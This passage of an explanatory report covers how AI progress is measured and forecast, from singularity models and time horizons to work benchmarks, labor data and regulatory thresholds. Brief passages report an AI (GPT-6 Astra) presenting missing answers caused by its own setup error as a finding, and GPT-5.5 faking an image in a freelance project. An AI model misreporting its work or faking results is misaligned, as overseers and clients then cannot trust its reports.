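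growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is its productivity.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower when the stepping-on-toes effect is stronger.
- β (beta) is higher when ideas get harder to find as A rises.

If AI does all the research, L equals computing power multiplied by A. With computing power fixed, substituting this into the equation gives r = 1 + λ − β. Suppose λ is 0.5. If β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.7, r is 0.8 and A grows more slowly than an exponential. A modest error in estimating λ or β can therefore change the kind of growth forecast.

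### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each AI system takes time to build its successor. Ord calls this time the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A can't reach infinity by any fixed date.

Suppose one series of AI systems squares its capability score every three months, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on. The score grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. In a second series, each generation adds only 1 point, but the first takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on. Infinitely many generations fit into 24 months, so the score passes every finite level within two years.

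The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If generations take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, over 12,000 of them fit into ten years, but no fixed period can hold infinitely many. According to Ord, a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains in A to add up to an unlimited one.

Doubling time can shrink even when generation time stays the same. In the series that squares its score, every generation takes 3 months, but the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. Shrinking doubling times show that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

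If generation times reach a minimum, as Ord expects, and each generation multiplies A by the same factor, growth would start as an exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI shortened the loop. It would then settle into a much steeper exponential and eventually level off.

### What survives a change of measure

Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date doesn't depend on the choice between two measures, as long as neither can rise without limit unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm meet this condition:

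| Growth of A | Growth of the logarithm of A |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Straight line |
| Exponential of an exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite at a certain date | Infinite at the same date |

Researchers who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential can therefore still agree about whether a model contains a singularity. They can't confirm a singularity from a few years of data, because whether one occurs depends on all later growth.

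The condition fails when one of the measures has a maximum. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system typically runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI makes 5 mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and the number falls by one each year:

| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Mean time between failures | Chance of an hour without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
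| 0 | 5 | 20 hours | 95% |
| 1 | 4 | 25 hours | 96% |
| 2 | 3 | 33 hours | 97% |
| 3 | 2 | 50 hours | 98% |
| 4 | 1 | 100 hours | 99% |
| 5 | 0 | Infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures becomes infinite in year 5 only because the AI has stopped making mistakes on this kind of work. Ord compares this to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates Schwarzschild had used.

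METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in METR's suite perfectly, however long they were. That AI might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation. Even an AI with infinite computing efficiency might be worse than people at work that has no clear way to score the results.

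AI progress could be dangerous without a singularity or any change in the shape of the curve. If AI sped up progress tenfold, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress, which Ord thinks could be enough to create many of the same risks. This speedup can be defined without a unit of capability, by comparing when the same systems would arrive with and without AI's help. But nobody can observe when they would have arrived without it, so forecasters have to estimate those dates by extending an older trend, and the estimates depend on the scale they use.

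## How the chosen measure changes forecast dates

Forecasters who agree on every measurement of AI can still give dates decades apart if they are forecasting slightly different events. The clearest evidence of this comes from surveys.

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would overtake people at work. According to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants received one version of the question and the rest received another:

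- High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year with a 50% chance | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that full automation takes longer because it also requires economic deployment. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Respondents may have pictured different things, such as translating a page for "task" and being a surgeon for "occupation". The two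 groups' forecasts were much closer for early arrival, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

Sarma and colleagues report that the phrasing of a question can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the target stays the same.

The forecast date also depends on choices analysts make after collecting the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each response and combine the curves. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an event by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 15%. The mean is 52%, which puts the group's 50% date before 2047, but the median is 40%, which puts it after 2047.

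In the newest survey in the series, from December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The surveys are now more useful as evidence of how question wording affects answers than as forecasts.

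### From a working week to a working year

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend doesn't have to ask people for a date, but still has to choose a threshold. The longest 50% time horizon in November 2026 was about a working week, or 40 hours. A month's work (167 hours) is therefore log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1 doublings away, and a year's work (about 2,000 hours) is 5.6.

An AI that just meets these thresholds fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon roughly ten times as long as its 80% horizon. If the gap is also tenfold for the strongest current model, its 80% horizon is about four hours, and reaching the thresholds at 80% success takes 3.3 more doublings.

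| Threshold | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| A month's work, 80% success | 5.4 | 19 months (mid-2028) | 38 months (early 2030) |
| A year's work, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| A year's work, 80% success | 9.0 | 32 months (mid-2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

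Every date in the table is calculated from the same measured horizon. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the forecast date for month-long tasks almost as much as switching to year-long tasks does. An error in the starting horizon matters less. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move each date by about four months at the faster pace and eight months at the slower one.

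The pace depends on which years the forecaster uses. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the entire record and 131 days for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, argued that developers were scaling up reinforcement learning unusually quickly and couldn't do so for much longer, so horizons would probably return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. This slowdown had not happened by November, although METR was using different tasks by then.

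Readers of the post noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to a slower trend after OpenAI's o3, while 50% horizons kept rising quickly, but METR considers the two trends very similar. If the readers are right, someone who needs reliable work should use the slower trend, which predicts that AI would complete a month's work with 80% success in early 2030 instead of mid-2028.

Such dates quickly become outdated. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling time of 170 days and forecast that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years, in 2029. Four years contain about 8.6 doublings at that pace. If each doubling takes 3.6 months instead, the same number takes 31 months, and the date moves to early 2028.

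### Whether a year's work is harder than a month's

The table assumes that a year-long project is much harder than a month-long one. Cotra questions this in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), where she also raised her forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 hours.

Several people can't usefully share a one-hour task such as fixing a failing test, because each step depends on the last. But they can divide a month-long project, with one person building an online shop's checkout and another its stock records. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

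If "consistently" means 80% success, going from a four-hour horizon to 80-hour tasks takes 4.3 doublings. At the recent pace, AI would reach 80-hour tasks in early 2028. If year-long projects could be divided into tasks of that length, AI could do them then too, instead of in mid-2029. Cotra doubts that dividing up projects will work this well, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

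One of her colleagues proposes measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. A project that takes one person a year and a large team six weeks would count as six weeks. If that is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in one person's working time should soon start to grow faster than exponentially, and the table's later dates would be too late.

### How one model turns measures into dates

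The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a model that combines several measures. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The simulation includes the help that AI gives to AI research. Its forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They concern three milestones:

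- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model's date for the first milestone depends on how much effective compute that milestone requires. The August 2026 version makes three separate estimates of this amount, using time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI.

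The group trusts time horizons less than it used to. Its members don't know how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upward.

Revenue is easy to observe, and the leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers. The group also has to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

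The group likes coding uplift best because its threshold is clearer. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the simplest version of the forecast extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

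Today's uplift is hard to measure, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Date of an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | High end of a METR trial that METR thinks understates the gain | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in April | Autumn 2027 |

All three methods predicted similar dates for an Automated Coder. The group found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

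AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements in the group's modelling since April 2025 had shifted its median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The forecasts after METR's assessment

The largest recent change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

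They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of one before 2029. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Several methods contributed to the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
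| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point adds to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is later if the model must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the speed-up then has to grow more slowly than it typically does in runs that match only the November figure. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not firmly establish why their earlier model had failed.

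The 1.7 is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2 or 2.1, respectively. At the low end, AI would be helping in November only as much as the forecasters assumed for May.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. He also distinguishes the events that people mean by "timelines", including when a capability arrives, when it first affects the physical world and when people can no longer change the outcome.

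Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from the second milestone to the third. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings don't show how quickly an automated AI researcher could produce systems that match experts in every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on collecting data outside AI research. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast, but it doesn't affect the date for the automated AI researcher.

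How closely progress has matched the group's original scenario depends on the indicator. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted when averaged over categories of prediction, 75% when averaged over individual predictions, and 84% when taking their median. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that, by METR's estimate, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue is ahead too. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

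### How earlier forecasts fared

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

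| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark (Todd) | End of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks (most forecasters) | End of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
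| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median researcher) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The forecasters were not too slow about everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

This record is a reason to take company leaders' short-range predictions seriously, but it doesn't prove that they forecast well. Progress in this period was faster than nearly everyone expected, so anyone who habitually predicted early dates would have scored well. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare and included his own.

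If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest will be a little over 50 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for that date would then be about one doubling too low, and her revised forecast of more than 100 hours would be about one doubling too high. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. Since a doubling takes less than four months at the recent pace, neither forecast would be off by much time.

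### Which measures made forecasters too slow

Percentage scores on hard benchmarks misled people because they rise slowly at first. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who counts percentage points expects another 2 points every six months, reaching 12% two and a half years after the 2% score. If the odds of success double every six months instead, the score reaches about 40% in the same period. Todd expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI reached 94% by September 2026.

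Averages over long periods caused a second error. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Cotra had similarly started from the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and adjusted only modestly for a faster pace.

Forecasts were furthest off where forecasters had no trend to extend. The forecasts of time horizons and revenue in the table were too late by months, while the researchers' forecast for famous mathematics problems appears to have been too late by about 28 years. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new insights. A series of results on easier open problems might have shown earlier that the gap was closing.

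Forecasters who correct for these mistakes could overshoot. Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he predicted would reach $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. A lesson from 18 months of acceleration also might not apply if developers run short of chips or electricity.

### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to forecast AI milestones. He planned to relate each system's capabilities to the computation used to train it, but concluded that the public record couldn't support this analysis.

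| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training computation | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both numbers, and none was released in 2026. A line through seven points can't show whether computation, better methods or more thinking time caused the improvement, even if it looks smooth. Companies choose what to disclose, so the gaps aren't random. A forecaster who treats the seven systems as typical is assuming that what companies keep secret is unrelated to how they make progress.

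Costa describes his data as a sample. METR has measured some open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the zero in the table partly reflects which systems and measurements he included. His selection doesn't as easily explain the lack of computation figures for the newest closed models.

The evidence also comes largely from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Costa uses a standard measure of concentration, which squares each source's share of the results and adds the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent number of equally large sources. For example, two sources with half the results each would give a sum of 0.5, and 1 divided by 0.5 is 2. Costa's data give a sum of 0.542, equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources, although 16 sources contributed results.

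Changing a test can affect most of the evidence at once. Costa compared seven systems on METR's old and new task suites and found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a seven-month doubling time on the old suite becomes 5.8 months on the new one. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, systems would then reach a horizon of one year's work in 33 months instead of 40, with no change in any model. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion between the suites would require testing about 31 systems on both.

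Agreement among several methods is also weaker evidence when they share data. If three methods each typically miss by a year and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by about seven months (12 ÷ √3). If the errors all come from the same faulty measurement, the average still typically misses by a year. Most of Lifland and colleagues' methods draw on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so the methods' agreement on 2027 deserves less weight than agreement among five independent forecasts would.

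For most targets, the evidence supports a forecast range of years, and a single month should be given only to illustrate stated assumptions. At the recent pace, "mid-2028" could be when AI can do a month's work at 80% success or a year's work at 50%, which would affect an employer differently. To justify a narrower range, forecasters most need a second organisation to measure the same models on its own long tasks, which would add much more than another extrapolation from METR's data.

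## From measured capability to effects on work and society

Knowing exactly when AI could do a month's work wouldn't be enough to calculate how many jobs would change. That number also depends on how reliable the AI is, how much checking it needs, what the law allows, what it costs, how many firms use it, and how much more of the work customers buy once its price falls.

### One occupation, step by step

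Suppose a country has 10,000 tax advisers. Each return takes an adviser five hours: two to question the client and collect documents, and three to prepare the return. Now suppose a new AI model can do the preparation. The table adds one step at a time, with made-up numbers.

| Step | Assumption | Adviser's time per return |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | The adviser does everything | 5 hours |
| Capability | The AI does all the preparation | 2 hours |
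| Reliability | The AI gets 20% of returns wrong, and an adviser redoes them | 2.6 hours |
| Supervision | An adviser spends half an hour on each return to find the wrong ones | 3.1 hours |
| Regulation | The law requires a fuller check, which takes an hour | 3.6 hours |
| Cost | The AI costs $20 a return and saves 1.4 hours at $50 an hour, so it is worth using | 3.6 hours |
| Adoption | Firms use the AI for half of all returns | 4.3 hours on average |
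| Demand | Lower prices lead people to buy 10% more returns | 4.7 hours for each return sold before |

After all the steps, the country needs about 5% fewer tax advisers, not the 60% fewer that a forecaster would expect from capability alone. If lower prices brought in 20% more returns instead of 10%, the country would need 3% more advisers than before.

A better model might change little. If the AI's error rate fell from 20% to 5%, an AI-prepared return would still take 3.15 hours, down from 3.6, because the client meetings and the legal check would take just as long. Abolishing the check would save more than twice as much time, but we couldn't predict from trends in test scores when a parliament would do that.

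Price can prevent adoption altogether. At $100 a return, no firm would use the AI to save $70 of an adviser's time. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. Their benchmark covers 11 fields in which they expect the top models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate.

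### From exposure to use

Economists often start with an occupation's exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up its tasks. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone too crude to show where AI may affect jobs first. It covers more than 900 US occupations and adds human necessity (how far the work needs a person) and demand elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). In the tax example, the client meetings and legal check involve human necessity, and the extra returns reflect demand elasticity.

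Another correction accounts for how much people actually use AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) counts a task only if a language model could in theory do it and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Work that Claude does alone gets full weight, and work that people do with its help gets half. If an adviser spends 30% of her time on letters that Claude writes alone and 20% on research that she does with Claude, her score would be 30% + 10% = 40%.

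In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Exposure explains only some of the variation in use. They also found that measures based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities shared by many occupations, which could affect Anthropic's figures.

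### How the choice of capacity shapes the expected effect

Forecasters who measure AI by its speed and the number of copies that can run tend to expect a larger supply of labour. If a company could run the equivalent of 42,000 tax advisers in a country with 10,000 human ones, the price of tax advice would probably fall. The human advisers' pay would probably fall too, unless they did something the copies couldn't.

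AI that can do research could speed up economic growth, because one discovery can raise output in every firm that uses it. It could also bring dangers sooner. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, an ability expected in six years arrives in three, but a safety law takes as long to pass as before.

If AI stays weak at judgement, people will spend more time supervising it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect even AI systems that score very high on work benchmarks to change jobs in this way rather than end them. Workers would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

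Weak data acquisition suggests that physical work will change more slowly. A plumber has to find out what is wrong behind a particular wall, and no collection of text contains the answer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

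### Benchmarks built from real work

Some newer benchmarks measure work more directly. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. One example is preparing a price quote for medical equipment. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

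In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied against human professionals on 47.6% of 220 tasks in blind tests, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* gives newer results from a version of the same test. It ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1,866, on a scale that sets a reference model at 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would beat that model about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't measure how often it matches a professional.

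OpenAI's researchers also found that models did the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, counting only the time the model runs. At that rate, a seven-hour task takes about four minutes. If a professional then spends an hour checking the result, the process is only about 6.5 times faster.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

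The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest figures as 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to July 2026 but gives the top score as 16.1%.

Better models probably account for only part of the increase. The testers also improved the scaffold and added a second agent that criticises each result until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

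In its Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on its own work. The project grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his job. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website by mid-2028. He expected to keep his job even after AI could do the tasks he tested.

The current version has 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model gets its own workspace, about as much context as a new hire would get, and a single attempt (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

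One of Astra's failures shows why. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

Progress can still change daily work one task at a time. The testers dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

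### Why one model gets very different scores

GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 2.5% of the RLI's projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the RLI.

Some of the difference comes from the work itself. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, while many RLI projects require video, sound or 3D models. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones, whereas the other two benchmarks supply only what the job needs. Software also contributes, because models in the RLI's Linux set-up can't use Photoshop and have to use less capable programs.

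The same work can get very different scores under different scoring rules. Suppose clients order ten reports with 20 requirements each, and every report the AI writes meets 13 of them. If testers count the requirements met, the AI scores 65%. If they compare its reports with a professional's, and the professional meets 12 requirements in seven reports and all 20 in the other three, the AI wins 70% of the comparisons. If clients accept only reports that meet all 20 requirements, its acceptance rate is 0%.

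The measured pass rate also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help show which model is ahead, but not how much freelance work that model can do.

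On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), AI success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take humans longer, so a forecaster can't use METR's time horizons to predict which freelance jobs AI will be able to do next.

Progress on ordinary office tasks seems to be more even. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The study found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, workers should get some warning before AI can do most of their tasks. The study left out work that a language model can't attempt in text, so this is less reassuring for animators than for office clerks.

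### The US economy in late 2026

The large gains on these benchmarks don't stand out in productivity figures. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

A real effect on productivity could be hard to see. Suppose AI saves half of all workers 4% of their time, raising output per hour by about 2%. If this gain takes three years, annual productivity growth is about 0.7 percentage points higher, which a recession or a change in the mix of industries could easily hide.

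*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' share would fall if AI shifted income from workers to owners. It could also fall without AI replacing anyone, because a boom in data-centre construction can raise chip companies' profits faster than wages.

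Studies of employment usually match each occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, with job records, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when technology companies were excluded.

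Other evidence points to little or no effect. *AI Isn't Coming For Your Job Yet and Maybe Never Will* (2026), by the consultancy Futurum, cites research by the Budget Lab at Yale that found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment. It argues that AI displacement would show up as layoffs, which remain close to normal, and attributes weak hiring to interest rates and uncertainty.

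The layoff argument is weak because a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which would affect beginners first. The two findings could also both be true. If 8% of workers in an occupation are under 26, a 16% fall in their number shrinks the occupation by only about 1.3%, which an economy-wide study could easily miss.

DEWR, Australia's employment department, found that from November 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The department doesn't regard this as definitive evidence of job losses from AI, partly because the result depends on some modelling choices. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that hiring of young people for exposed jobs has slowed, and unlikely that total employment has fallen by much so far.

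### Economic indicators as the measure of progress

There is a good case for Lewis's view that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. They reflect every step in the tax example, from reliability to demand, and a developer can't raise national productivity by training a model on benchmark questions.

GDP leaves out some of the benefits of generative AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives US consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it. GDP may even fall when someone fixes a boiler with a free chatbot's help instead of hiring a repairer.

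The more serious objection is that economic indicators come too late to serve as a warning. Suppose firms take two years to adopt a new ability widely enough to affect the statistics. If the longest time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in those two years. Some dangers may give no economic signal beforehand. For example, a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not affect GDP until an attack reduced it.

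Economic data are therefore best for checking forecasts about the economy, while warnings have to come from capability tests. Entry-level hiring and the RLI's automation rate fall between the two, since both can change well before total employment does.

### Computation thresholds in law

Governments and companies also base rules on measurements of AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

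Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, made the case for such a threshold during the negotiations over the Act. Computation tends to go with capability, and regulators can estimate it from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds of training

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can check this figure against budgets and logs. The number of users might also indicate how much harm a model could do, but nobody knows that number until after release.

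Bas warned against fixing the computation threshold permanently. He cites estimates that better methods halve the computation needed for the same language performance every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with 7 to 150 times less computation. A law that kept the same threshold would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as capable.

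### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Company safety frameworks usually set thresholds for what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is twice the earlier pace of progress.

Such thresholds track danger more directly than computation does, but they depend on uncertain tests. If a rule applied to any model that could complete 15% of the RLI's projects, GPT-5.5 would be well above the limit when graded by the AI judge and well below it when graded by people. Developers also often run the tests themselves, and can get a low score by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

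### When the measure and the risk come apart

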